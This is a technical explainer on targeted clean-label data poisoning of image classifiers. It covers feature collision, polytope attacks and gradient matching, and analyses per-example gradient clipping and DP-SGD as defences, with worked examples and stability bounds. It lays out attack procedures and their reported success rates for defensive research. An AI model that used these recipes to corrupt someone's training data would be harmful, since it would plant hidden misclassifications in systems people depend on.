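# Targeted data poisoning and per-example gradient clipping as a defence

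## What targeted poisoning and gradient clipping are

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone alters or adds to a machine-learning model's training examples, without modifying the model directly. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to give a chosen wrong label to one particular input, or a handful of inputs, while its accuracy on everything else stays the same. Per-example gradient clipping changes the training procedure to cap how far any single training example can move the model in one update. It comes from work on privacy, and researchers have since proposed it as a defence against poisoning.

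*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the attack with a security system that classifies images of suitcases as safe or unsafe. An attacker wants the system to pass their own suitcase. They have no access to the scanner, but they can get slightly altered images into the system's training set. A human checker sees ordinary luggage in these images and labels each one correctly. The owners train the system, find no problems when they test it on held-out data, and deploy it. It seems to work normally until it scans the attacker's suitcase and classifies it as safe.

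The picture of that suitcase is the target. The altered training pictures are the poisons, and k is the number of poisons. They are called clean-label poisons because they carry the labels a human would give them. The held-out test would not alert the owners to the attack. When Geiping and colleagues ran attacks of this kind on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, accuracy on the other test images fell by about a tenth of a percentage point.

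Indiscriminate poisoning, also called "availability" poisoning, has the cruder aim of making the model worse overall. A scanner under that attack would misclassify so many suitcases that somebody would notice. A backdoor attack is closer to the luggage example. The attacker plants a trigger in the training data, such as a small white square in the corner of some images, along with a wrong label. The trained model then gives that label to any input with the square on it. For luggage, the trigger could be a sticker that works on every suitcase. The attacker has to put the sticker on, so they need control over the input at test time as well as over the training data. Targeted poisoning needs no trigger and leaves the target unaltered, but the attacker has to pick the target in advance. The US standards body NIST lists all three under separate headings in the 2023 edition of its taxonomy of attacks.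 The distinction is less clear in the research literature, where Geiping and colleagues describe their attack as in effect a backdoor that only one image can trigger.

### What the attacker knows and controls

A poisoning result means little without its threat model, which lists what the attacker may know and do. None of the attackers here can edit the model's parameters or interfere with the training procedure, but the other assumptions about them vary a good deal.

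Studies differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. The attacker in *Witches' Brew* knows the architecture of the victim's network, but not its random starting values, the order of the training examples, or the random crops and flips applied to the images during training. Other studies assume a "white-box" attacker, who knows much more. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020), which tested clipping as a general defence, assumes at least partial knowledge of the training data, the learning algorithm and the model's parameters. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same assumption, on the grounds that attacks built on a stand-in model do far worse and so understate the threat.

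The number of poisons is usually small. A common budget is 1% of the training set, or 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Some attacks use only one poison and are called one-shot attacks, as opposed to multi-poison attacks. Each altered image must also stay close to the original. A typical rule lets each pixel value change by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

An attacker who can choose labels could add the target itself to the training set under the wrong label, and a network with enough capacity would learn that label. Under the clean-label rule, the attacker can't do this and has to rely on changes to the images that a checker will overlook.

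The victim may train a model from scratch or re-train a finished one. A white-box attacker can inspect a finished model and build poisons for it, but the random parameters used to start training from scratch do not exist yet when the attacker makes the poisons. Hong and colleagues, for instance, train on clean data for 100 epochs (passes through the data) and then for 50 more with the poisons mixed in. The most restricted form of re-training is transfer learning with a frozen network, which trains only a last layer. Xu and colleagues test that form with 250 images per class. An attack that works on a frozen network may do little against one trained from scratch.

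Researchers also define success differently. Geiping and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model gives the target the exact label the attacker wanted at the end of training. Hong and colleagues count any misclassification of the target at any epoch of re-training, provided the relative accuracy drop (the accuracy lost, divided by the accuracy of the clean, undefended model) stays under 0.05. The second criterion is much easier for an attacker to meet, so the two papers' success rates are not directly comparable.

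### One step of training

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them, and θ stands for the whole list. A loss function measures how badly the network does on a training example. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training repeatedly moves the parameters a short way in the direction opposite to the gradient.

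We can see this in a model with a single parameter w that predicts w · x. If w is 1 and the training example is x = 2 with correct answer 3, the model predicts 2. The squared error is 1, and the gradient is 2 · (2 − 3) · 2 = −4. With a learning rate (the step size, written η) of 0.05, the step increases w from 1 to 1.2. The model now predicts 2.4, and the squared error is 0.36.

Real training handles a batch of n examples at a time, often 100 or so, picked at random. It averages their gradients and takes one step:

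θ ← θ − η · (1/n) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

This is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A poisoned example affects the model only through this sum. When the example is in a batch, its gradient is one of the n terms, and the formula does not limit the size of that term.

### Clipping and DP-SGD

Per-example clipping supplies the limit. Write ‖g‖ for the length of a gradient, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and pick a clipping norm C. In the notation of *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026),

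Clip(g) = g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

Clipping scales any gradient longer than a threshold C down to length C and leaves the rest unchanged. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays the same. Clipping can shorten a gradient but doesn't change its direction, so a poisoned example that pushes the model in a harmful direction still pushes it that way after clipping.

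The formula owes its wide use to Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, who wanted to train networks without exposing anybody's data. Their algorithm, DP-SGD, clips each example's gradient and then adds random noise z to the sum:

θ ← θ − η · (1/n) · (Clip(g₁) + … + Clip(gₙ) + z), with z drawn from N(0, σ²C²I)

Each entry of z is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σC. The factor σ is the noise multiplier. (Conventions differ. As *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) points out, some papers use σ for the standard deviation itself, and at C = 0.1 that makes a tenfold difference.)

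Clipping limits how much one example can contribute to the gradient, and the noise then hides a contribution of that size. The noise is added to every parameter, so its total size can be large. With a million parameters, a batch of 100, C = 1 and σ = 1, the noise in the averaged gradient has a length of about 10, while the clipped average can be no longer than 1. Much of that noise cancels over many steps, but it usually still lowers accuracy. Setting σ to zero leaves only clipping, which gives no privacy guarantee but still limits each example's contribution. Results reported for "DP-SGD" as a defence may mostly reflect the effect of the noise.

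### Clipping each example or clipping the batch

Ordinary deep learning also uses gradient clipping, for reasons unrelated to privacy or poisoning. Abadi and colleagues note that in that setting it usually suffices to clip after averaging. *On the Convergence and Calibration of Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2021) attributes the difference between batch-level and per-example clipping to the order of operations. Batch-level clipping averages the gradients and then clips the result, while per-example clipping clips each gradient before averaging.

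In this example, a model with two parameters trains on a batch of ten examples. Nine clean examples each have the gradient (1, 0), and one poisoned example has the gradient (0, 40). Before clipping, the average gradient is (0.9, 4.0), which has length 4.1. The clipping threshold, C, is 1.

| Treatment | Push in the clean direction | Push in the poison's direction |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 0.9 | 4.0 |
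| Batch-level clipping | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| Per-example clipping | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Batch-level clipping shortens the step, but it shrinks every gradient in the batch by the same factor, so the poison still outweighs the nine clean examples combined by more than four to one. Per-example clipping shrinks only the poison's gradient, reducing it to a ninth of the combined clean gradient.

In general, *DataGuard* (2026) gives batch-level clipping a sensitivity (the most that swapping one example can change the result) of 2C, because the clipped gradient has length at most C before and after the swap but may reverse direction completely. With per-example clipping, a swap can move the average by at most 2C/n, which in this batch of ten is 0.2 rather than 2.

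Researchers testing a defence might clip the batch gradient mainly because this takes less computation than clipping each example's gradient. Many software libraries give no easy access to per-example gradients, and *How to DP-fy ML* reports that computing them is the slowest part of DP-SGD. Geiping and colleagues faced this problem when they tested differentially private training against their own attack. To make the test scale, they clipped only at the level of the batch, kept C at 1, and varied the noise. Their result is therefore evidence about the effect of noise, but they did not test per-example clipping.

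### Why batch normalisation gets in the way

Per-example clipping requires each example to have its own gradient. Batch normalisation, a type of layer common in image networks, prevents this by making the result for each example depend on the rest of the batch. It subtracts the batch average from each internal value in the network and divides by the batch's standard deviation. If three images produce the values 1, 2 and 3, the 2 becomes 0. If the third image produced 30 instead, the 2 would become about −0.67, even though the second image is the same.

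With batch normalisation, the loss on one image depends on every other image in the batch, so the batch's loss no longer splits into one term per example. A poisoned image can change what the network computes for the clean images in its batch, and therefore their gradients. Clipping the poison's own gradient, however that is defined, would not bound this effect. *Opacus* (2021), which describes a library for private training in PyTorch, excludes batch normalisation because of this dependence between examples. According to the paper, the library's validator recommends layer, instance or group normalisation instead, all of which average within a single example. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025) found that group normalisation was the most common choice among studies in medical imaging and related fields that reported one.

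The ResNet-18 that *Witches' Brew* attacks on CIFAR-10 contains batch normalisation, so defending it with per-example clipping means altering the network as well. If the attack then fails, the altered layers might be part of the reason. Ruling that out requires attacking the same altered network without clipping.

### Three meanings of "worst case"

Security researchers like to judge a defence by the worst case, and in this literature the phrase has at least three meanings.

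"Worst-case" can mean the best-informed attacker. Hong and colleagues use it this way in their 2020 claim that DP-SGD, which clips gradients and adds noise, mitigates worst-case targeted attacks. They also test clipping without noise. Their attacker sees the model and its parameters and makes clean-label poisons that filters for odd-looking data have trouble catching. But the attacker uses one particular method, with at most 10,000 optimisation steps per poison, and the success rate is the share of 100 targets, all from a single class, on which the attack succeeds. The claim is therefore about how often a well-informed attacker succeeds across a set of targets. Even if that rate is low, the attack could succeed every time on a few of them.

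Those few targets are the worst case in another sense, because they are the easiest to flip. This worst case matters to anyone with a specific input to protect, and also when the attacker would be satisfied with getting any one of a thousand suitcases through and can choose the easiest. Xu and colleagues also use "worst-case" for the opposite, the targets that are hardest to poison, when they judge how strong an attack is. For defence, they want the most vulnerable targets found and protected.

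The phrase can also cover any poison whatsoever within a budget, including poisons nobody has thought of yet. Differential privacy makes a promise of this kind. In the definition that Abadi and colleagues use, a training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets d and d′ that differ by the presence of one example, and for every set S of possible trained models,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

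The extra example can be anything, and S can be the set of models that fail to flag the attacker's suitcase. For batches of 1% of the data, a noise multiplier of 4 and 10,000 steps, Abadi and colleagues compute an ε of about 1.26 at δ = 0.00001, so adding one example can raise the probability of any outcome to at most about 3.5 times its original value, plus δ. The proof depends on the noise, and clipping alone does not satisfy this definition for any useful ε. A guarantee that clipping alone protects against every possible poison would need a different argument.

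## How targeted attacks steer training

An attacker who poisons data controls the pixels of a few training images. What they want is a particular prediction, and the victim's entire training run stands between the two. Geiping and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem with two levels. Let x_t be the target, y_adv the wrong label the attacker wants for it, and N the number of training images. Δ_i is the change to image i, which is zero for every clean image and stays within the pixel limit for each of the k poisons. The attacker's problem is then

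minimise over Δ: loss(x_t, y_adv; θ*(Δ)),

where θ*(Δ) minimises over θ: (1/N) · [loss(x₁ + Δ₁, y₁; θ) + … + loss(x_N + Δ_N, y_N; θ)]

The lower line is ordinary training with the poisons mixed in, and the quantity in it is the training loss. The upper line is the attacker's loss, which measures how far the trained model is from giving the target the wrong label.

Researchers have solved this problem directly for simple models such as logistic regression. With a deep network, even checking one candidate set of poisons requires training a network. Improving the set by gradient descent is harder still, because the attacker must differentiate through every step of SGD to find how each pixel affects the final prediction. MetaPoison, a 2020 attack, approximated this by differentiating through two training steps at a time and averaging over 24 networks at different stages of training. By Geiping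 and colleagues' count, it took as much computation as nearly 9,000 epochs of ordinary training.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) did the full calculation in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, computing exact gradients through whole training runs. Storing the intermediate results of every operation would take terabytes even for MNIST, a small set of handwritten digits, so they saved a few checkpoints and re-ran the training between them. With standard training routines the gradients were often infinite or useless, so they also altered the network to make the outcome of training vary more smoothly with the data. By changing 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, they cut the altered network's overall accuracy from 92% to 78%. The same images cut an unaltered network's accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%. This was an indiscriminate attack with no tight pixel limit, so it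 doesn't show how well the method would work against a single target under the clean-label rule. The targeted attacks in common use all replace the two-level problem with an easier one.

### Feature collision

An image classifier can be split into two parts. The earlier layers turn an image x into a list of numbers f(x), its features, and the last layer separates the classes with linear boundaries in the space of those features. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, attack through the features. They take an ordinary image b, the base, from the class they want the target to end up in. They then look for a poison that resembles the base to a human and the target to the network:

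p = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(x_t)‖² + β · ‖x − b‖²

The first term pulls the poison's features towards the target's. The second keeps the poison's pixels close to the base's, so that a human checker still gives it the base's label. β sets the balance between the two terms.

The search starts from the base image and alternates two operations. A gradient step changes the pixels to bring the image's features closer to the target's. Then a weighted average of the new image and the base moves the pixels part of the way back toward the base. Shafahi and colleagues repeated this up to 1,000 times per poison in their main experiment.

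A small example shows how such a poison changes the last layer. Suppose the layer gives each image the score w · f(x), and the model classifies the image as a frog if the score is positive and as an airplane if it is negative. There are two features, and w = (1, 0). The target is an airplane with features (−1, 2), so its score is −1. The poison is a correctly labelled photograph of a frog with features (−0.9, 2.1). Its score is −0.9, so the model misclassifies it as an airplane. One step of logistic regression on the poison, with a learning rate of 0.5, changes w to about (0.68, 0.75). This raises the poison's score to about 0.96, but it also raises the target's score to about 0.8, so the model now classifies the target as a frog. A typical frog at (3, 0) and a typical airplane at (−3, 0) are still classified correctly.

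The target's predicted class flips because the step adds a multiple of f(p) to w, which raises the score of any other image x in proportion to f(p) · f(x). This product is large for the target because its features are nearly the same as the poison's. The target isn't in the training set, so no training example pulls its score back down.

The method depends on f staying the same, so it suits re-training of the last layer alone. Shafahi and colleagues tested it on InceptionV3, a network already trained on ImageNet (a collection of over a million photographs). They re-trained only the last layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 images of each plus one poison. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each time with a different test image as the target. The attack succeeded every time, and the median confidence in the wrong label was 99.6%. Overall accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average.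 The decision boundary rotated by an average of 23 degrees, mostly in the first epoch.

Shafahi and colleagues caution that such attacks should not generally be expected to succeed every time. They trained a last layer with 2,048 weights on only 1,801 examples, so it could fit every example exactly, including the poison. They also assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the frozen network but no knowledge of the other training data.

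A single poison fails when all the layers train, as Shafahi and colleagues found with a small CIFAR-10 network that started from pretrained weights. Retraining hardly moved the decision boundary, but it changed the early layers until the poison's features were back among those of the other frogs, while the target's stayed among those of the airplanes. To keep the poison and target features together, they made 50 poisons by blending a copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into 50 different base images. This raised the success rate to about 60% when the target was a bird and the poisons were dogs, but blending also makes the poisons easier to detect.

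### Surrounding the target

Feature collision also fails easily when the attacker doesn't know the victim's network, because a poison that is close to the target in one network's feature space may not be close in another's. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, loosen the requirement that a poison be close to the target by placing several poisons around it. If the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, with non-negative weights that sum to 1, then any linear classifier that labels every poison "ship" must also label the target "ship". This is because the margin by which "ship" outscores any other class is a linear function of the features, so the target's margin is a weighted average of the poisons' margins, which are all positive. The set of all such averages of the poisons' features is a convex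 polytope, so the method is called the convex polytope attack.

Zhu and colleagues used a collection of stand-in networks to build their poisoned images, then put five of these among the 500 images used to re-train a victim network's last layer. Feature collision succeeded no more than half the time on any of the eight victim networks, while the polytope attack's success rate was close to or above half on most of them. When every layer was re-trained, the polytope attack almost always failed until the researchers built the polytope at several depths of the network at once.

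In *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues observe that the optimisation does not push the target any deeper once it is just inside the polytope, so a small difference between networks can put it outside again. They fix all the weights at 1/k, which holds the target near the centre. This also removes the slowest part of the computation, which had taken about 15 of the 17 GPU-hours needed for five poisons. Their version runs 11 to 12 times faster and succeeds more often. Feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching are still the standard test cases. *SAGE* (2026), a method for cleaning poisoned datasets, uses these three as its representative clean-label attacks.

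### Gradient matching

In gradient matching, the attack in *Witches' Brew*, the attacker tries to make correctly labelled images that contribute much the same gradient as a mislabelled target would. A mislabelled target in the training set would contribute the gradient of the attacker's loss at every step that included it, so training would reduce that loss, but the clean-label rule forbids adding one. Gradient matching does not rely on a fixed feature space.

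An exact copy would have to match at every θ the victim passes through. Geiping and colleagues consider this infeasible because the lengths of gradients change dramatically over the course of training. They match only the direction. With a for the gradient of the attacker's loss and s for the sum of the k poisons' gradients, the attack minimises

B = 1 − (a · s) / (‖a‖ · ‖s‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. B is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they point in opposite directions. The gradients cover the parameters of every layer, whereas feature collision uses only the output of the second-to-last layer.

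The procedure runs as follows:

1. Take a network trained on clean data and hold its parameters fixed.
2. Pick k training images that already carry the label wanted for the target, and give each a small random perturbation.
3. Shift, crop or flip the images at random, as the victim's training will, and compute B.
4. Adjust the perturbations to lower B, cut them back to the pixel limit, and return to step 3. Do this 250 times.
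5. Repeat from eight random starts and keep the set of poisons with the lowest B.

The attacker never has to re-train a network, and each step involves only the poisons and the target. When the victim trained with random shifts and flips, the attack succeeded 91.25% of the time if the attacker also used them in step 3, and 32.5% of the time if the attacker did not. An attacker who expects noisy training can also add simulated noise in that step.

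Matching the two gradients' lengths as well as their directions made the attack weaker. When Geiping and colleagues replaced the cosine with the ordinary distance between the gradients, the success rate on the same network fell from 91.25% to 61.25%. The ordinary distance worked better only in unusually thin networks.

### When training lowers the attacker's loss

The poisons match the target's gradient at one fixed θ, but the victim starts from different random parameters and passes through thousands of others. Geiping and colleagues prove a proposition about when this is enough. Write A for the attacker's loss, T for the training loss, ∇A and ∇T for their gradients, and γ for the angle between those gradients. Suppose that ∇A never changes faster than at some rate L as θ moves. Then a step of gradient descent on the training loss, with learning rate η, also lowers the attacker's loss whenever

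η · L < cos γ · ‖∇A‖ / ‖∇T‖

The step moves θ by −η∇T, which to a first approximation lowers A by η · ‖∇A‖ · ‖∇T‖ · cos γ. The curvature of A can undo at most η² · L · ‖∇T‖² of that decrease, and the inequality means that the decrease is larger than this amount. If the angle γ is under 90 degrees, a small enough step always satisfies the inequality. The ratio of lengths is inverted in the paper's main text but correct in the appendix proof.

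A further claim in the proposition is that if the cosine stays above some positive value from some point on, the gradient of the attacker's loss shrinks to zero, so training settles at a stationary point of A. This doesn't follow from the stated conditions. One counterexample has a single parameter θ, with T = ½(θ − 1)² and A = ½(θ − 2)², starting from θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5. Both gradients point the same way throughout and the inequality holds at each step, yet training converges to θ = 1, where A still has a slope of −1. The attacker's loss falls throughout training, but training ends when the training loss T reaches a minimum. Experiments are needed to determine whether A is low enough by then to flip the target.

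Geiping and colleagues also measured whether the gradients stay aligned during training. They trained a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, and tracked the cosine between ∇A and the batch gradients. Early in training, the cosine was positive with or without poisons in the data. After that, it stayed positive only in the poisoned run. The alignment made at one θ had therefore carried over to other values of θ, at least on average.

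### How often gradient matching works

Geiping and colleagues reported these results in 2020 for attacks on undefended networks trained from scratch. They counted an attack as successful only if the network predicted the attacker's chosen label.

| Victim | Share of data poisoned | Pixel limit (of 255) | Trials | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, authors' own set-up | 1% | 16 | 10 targets, 8 training runs each | 90% |
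| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, shared benchmark | 1% | 8 | 100 | 45–55% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10, shared benchmark | 1% | 8 | 100 | 7–8% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.05% | 8 | 10 targets, 1 run each | 80% |

In the first row's set-up, attacks using the feature collision objective succeeded 1.25% of the time, and attacks using the bullseye objective succeeded 3.75% of the time. On the shared benchmark, the lower ResNet-18 figure is for poisons made with one stand-in network, and the higher figure is for poisons made with four.

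The VGG11 row shows how the attack performs when the attacker guesses the wrong architecture, since these poisons were made for a ResNet-18. Making the poisons on a mixture of three architectures, including VGG11, raised the VGG11 figure to 35%. The ImageNet result was new at the time because earlier attacks needed too much computation to run at that scale, but it is based on ten training runs, of which eight succeeded. Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet set to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose models they could not inspect. With pixel changes limited to 32, the trained model mislabelled the target in one run out of five.

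In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) trained their own ResNet-18s on the 100 poisoned datasets that Geiping and colleagues had made for the benchmark. They also found a success rate of 45% after 200 epochs, but only 25% after 40. With 20 new datasets and a pixel limit of 16, the rate after 40 epochs was 90%. The looser pixel limit therefore seems to explain much of the gap between the first two rows of the table. All these figures are averages over targets, and Xu and colleagues report substantial variation between targets.

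### What clipping can and cannot reach

In feature collision, a single poison with an unusually large gradient can be enough for the attack to succeed. In the example with the frog and the airplane, the last layer misclassifies the poison, so the poison's gradient has a length of about 1.6. The typical frog at (3, 0), which the layer already classifies correctly, has a gradient of length about 0.14. A clipping norm of 0.5 leaves the typical frog's gradient unchanged and cuts the poison's by more than two thirds. After one clipped step on the poison, the target's score is still negative, at about −0.44, so the model still classifies the target as an airplane.

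A second clipped step brings the score to about 0.12, which flips the classification. This calculation ignores the clean examples, which would push the score the other way. But a last layer that can fit every training example, like the one Shafahi and colleagues re-trained, can still fit a clipped poison if training continues long enough. Clipping slows this attack, and how much it protects depends on C, the number of steps, and how strongly the clean data counteracts the poison.

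Clipping has less effect on gradient matching because the attack spreads its influence across hundreds of poisons, so none of them needs an unusually large gradient. Over an epoch, forty poisons with gradients of length 1, all pointing the same way, push the model as far as one poison with a gradient of length 40. Clipping at C = 1 reduces the single poison's push from 40 to 1 but doesn't change the forty smaller gradients. The attack also optimises the direction of the gradients, which clipping preserves.

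If the poisons' gradients differ in length, clipping only the longer ones can turn the poisons' combined gradient away from the direction the attacker chose. Clipping can also change the poisons' influence relative to clean examples, reducing it if the poisons have the longer gradients and increasing it if the clean examples do.

Some of the poisons in the dataset may also be unnecessary. Yang and colleagues looked for the smallest subset of a poison set that still made the attack succeed, and called its members effective poisons. Without them, the remaining poisons could not flip the target. Only 8% (about 40) of 500 poisons made by gradient matching for training from scratch were effective, compared with about 90% of 500 made by the bullseye attack for re-training a last layer. Nobody can test every subset of 500 images, so an even smaller set might have been enough.

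They attribute the difference to the number of dimensions the poisons have to match. The gradient of a linear last layer is proportional to the features, so an attack that matches features also aligns that layer's gradients, and it can alter most base images enough to do this within the pixel limit. When the network is trained from scratch, the poisons have to match the gradient of the whole network, which has far more entries. Only a few base images happen to be near a point where a small pixel change brings that gradient close enough to the target's.

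If about 40 images produce the attack's effect, clipping has fewer examples to restrain than the size of the poison set suggests. At a batch size of 128, an epoch of CIFAR-10 has 391 batches, so only about one batch in ten would contain an effective poison. Clipping could still miss these poisons if their gradient norms are no larger than those of clean images. Yang and colleagues found that effective poisons were not the examples with the highest loss, and that discarding high-loss examples mostly removed clean data. Loss and gradient norm usually rise together, which suggests that capping the norm would not single out the effective poisons either.

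## Theory: what a cap on each example limits

### The direct push of a poison

If a batch of n examples contains k poisons, their clipped gradients add up to a vector no longer than kC. In one step of SGD, the poisons' own gradients can therefore move the parameters by at most

η · k · C / n

The poisons reach this limit only if every poison's gradient has length C or more before clipping and all the gradients point the same way. Poisons in different batches move the model less in any one step, but the limit over an epoch is the same because each poison still contributes up to ηC/n once.

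Hong and colleagues re-trained some of their models for 50 epochs with a learning rate of 0.08 and batches of 100, and tried clipping norms C between 0.1 and 8. With C = 0.1, a single poison can move the parameters by up to 0.08 · 0.1 / 100 = 0.00008 each time it comes up, or 0.004 over the 50 epochs. With C = 8, the total is 0.32. These figures hold for plain SGD. Momentum carries part of each step into later ones, so at the common setting of 0.9, both totals become ten times as large.

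For a two-class linear classifier, the limit translates into a condition on the target. Call the size of the target's score, w · x_t, its margin, m. If w changes by a vector of length r, the target's score changes by at most r · ‖x_t‖. The direct push of k poisons over E epochs therefore cannot flip the target as long as

m > E · η · k · C · ‖x_t‖ / n

Suppose the target's features have length 5 and its margin is 0.1. With C = 0.1, one poison can change the score by at most 0.004 · 5 = 0.02, so the attacker needs at least five. With C = 8 the formula allows a change of 1.6, and one poison may be enough. (With more than two classes, the right-hand side grows by a factor of √2, because a poison can raise one class's score and lower another's at the same time.)

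A clipping norm of 8 might have no effect in this case. In two-class logistic regression, an example's gradient is its feature vector multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. If the poison's feature vector also has length 5, its gradient can't be longer than 5, so a cap of 8 never changes it.

### How clean examples can amplify the push

The limit applies only to the poison's own gradient. But once a poison has changed the parameters, training computes all later gradients, including those of the clean examples, at slightly different parameter values.

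In some models, a tiny change to a parameter during training is enough to change the outcome. Suppose a model has a single parameter w, and every clean example has the loss (w² − 1)²/4. This loss has minima at 1 and −1 and is almost flat near w = 0. If training has reached w = 0.00004, the clean examples alone will take w to 1. One poisoned step with C = 0.1 can move w by 0.00008, to just below zero, and the clean examples then take it to −1. The final value of w differs by 2, which is 25,000 times the change made by the poisoned step. Clipping the clean gradients slows training but doesn't change which minimum w reaches.

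Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, analyse how far two training runs can drift apart when their data differ in one example. Compare a run that includes the poison with a run that uses the same batches but leaves the poison's place empty, and let d be the distance between their parameters. Suppose that no example's gradient changes faster than at some rate L as θ moves. For clipped batches, their argument gives

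new d ≤ (1 + ηL) · old d + ηC/n

with the last term present only in steps that include the poison. Clipping the clean examples does not upset this, since clipping two vectors to the same length limit never moves them further apart.

The factor (1 + ηL) compounds at every step. One of the training sets that Hong and colleagues used has 10,000 customer purchase records, so 50 epochs at a batch size of 100 take 5,000 steps. With η = 0.08, C = 0.1 and a very small L of 0.01, the poison's total effect could reach about 0.05, or thirteen times the direct push of 0.004. With L = 0.1, a difference from the first step could grow by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁷, so the bound is too large to rule anything out. Real training rarely amplifies differences at the maximum rate in every step, but capping the poison's gradient does not prevent this amplification.

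### When the direct limit is the whole limit

A step on clean examples never pushes the two runs further apart if every example's loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) and smooth (L is finite), and the learning rate is at most 2/L. The factor (1 + ηL) then becomes 1, so the direct limit of 0.004 or 0.32 also covers the indirect effects. If the poison replaces a clean example instead of filling an empty place, the limit doubles because the run also loses that example's gradient.

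For SGD on one example at a time, Hardt and colleagues turn this into a bound on the loss at any test input, including the attacker's target. Replacing one of N training examples changes that loss, averaged over the random order of the examples, by at most 2G²/N times the sum of all the learning rates, where G is the length of the longest gradient any example can have. One factor of G measures how far the example can move the model, and the other measures how strongly the loss at the test input responds. Clipping at C can replace only the first factor with C. The bound also grows with every step, so it allows a poison a larger effect when training runs longer.

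Strong convexity removes this dependence on training time. A strongly convex loss curves upwards by at least some amount h in every direction, so clean steps pull the two runs back together and the effect of k poisons levels off at about kC/(hN). Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that training adds after clipping, provides this curvature. With h = 0.01, C = 0.1 and 10,000 training examples, one poison shifts the parameters by about 0.001, however many epochs follow.

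These results assume that the clipped gradients are still the gradients of a convex loss. *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent* (Song, Steinke and colleagues, 2020) proves this for convex generalized linear models, which include two-class logistic regression. For these models, per-example clipping amounts to training on a different convex loss, which follows the original near its minimum and continues as a straight line where the gradient would exceed C. Huber's loss in robust statistics is built the same way to limit the influence of outliers.

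The loss altered by clipping can have a different minimum from the original. Suppose a model estimates one number θ by squared error, with 60% of the data at 0 and 40% at 1. Ordinary training finds the mean, 0.4. If each example's gradient, θ − y, is clipped at 0.1, the larger group has more influence on the result, and training settles at about 0.07 however long it runs. Song and colleagues warn that a low clipping norm can cause a lasting bias of this kind.

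They also warn that clipping can produce update directions that are not the gradient of any natural convex function. This happens in softmax regression, which is logistic regression for three or more classes. Clipping an example's gradient there changes how its components vary with one another, and in general no single loss has the clipped vectors as its gradients. The two-run argument then no longer applies, although the original problem was convex.

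Smoothness also matters, because some losses have kinks where the gradient jumps. *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* (2020) gives a bound with two terms for full-batch gradient descent on convex losses with such kinks. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows. The second is the square root of the sum of the squared learning rates, which does not depend on the size of the dataset. For 5,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.08 on 10,000 examples, the first term is 0.04 and the second is about 5.7, before both are multiplied by the same constant.

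Neural network losses are not convex, so none of these stronger results covers them. Hardt and colleagues have a result for non-convex losses, but it assumes that the learning rate shrinks during training and that the altered example appears late, when the steps are already small. That gives little reassurance about a poison that appears 50 times at a fixed learning rate. Anyone who wants a guarantee from clipping alone for a trained network has to compute it for that network and dataset.

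### The price of an attack

Clipping can still increase the number of poisons an attack needs. For example, a batch of 100 might contain 99 clean examples with gradients of length 1 and one poison with a gradient of length 7.46, the average ratio that Hong and colleagues measured in a successful attack. If all the gradients point the same way, the poison supplies 7.46 / 106.46, or about 7%, of their total length. Clipping at C = 1 cuts its share to 1%, so the attacker would need seven poisons in the batch to get back to 7%.

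The seven poisons don't have to share a batch, since their pushes add up over an epoch. In general, the attacker needs roughly as many clipped poisons as the original ratio of lengths, provided that ratio is small compared with the batch size. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 500 images is large enough for an attacker to use seven poisons in place of one. Hong and colleagues also conclude that an attacker can neutralise the clipping norm by adding poisons.

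How many more poisons the attacker needs under clipping depends on how large C is relative to the clean gradients. With C = 4 in the same batch, one poison keeps a share of 3.9%, and a second brings the total to 7.5%, so the attacker needs only one extra image. If the poisons' gradients are no longer than the clean ones, the attacker needs no extra images. Gradient matching can work with such poisons.

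Assuming that all gradients have equal length also overstates how strongly the clean examples resist the poison. In a trained model, the clean gradients point in many directions and nearly cancel, because training converges where their sum is close to zero. A clipped poison gradient with 1% of the total gradient length in its batch may therefore supply most of the batch's net gradient. The clean gradients begin to oppose it only as the model moves away from the point of convergence.

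### When a lower cap only slows training

Suppose C is below the length of every gradient in the batch. Clipping then gives all of them length C, and the SGD update becomes

θ ← θ − η · C · (average of the gradients' directions)

The clipping norm now appears only as a multiplier of the learning rate. Training with η = 0.08 and C = 0.05 is the same as with η = 0.04 and C = 0.1. The poison's share of a batch of 100 stays at 1% in both cases, so lowering C further does not weaken the poison relative to the clean examples.

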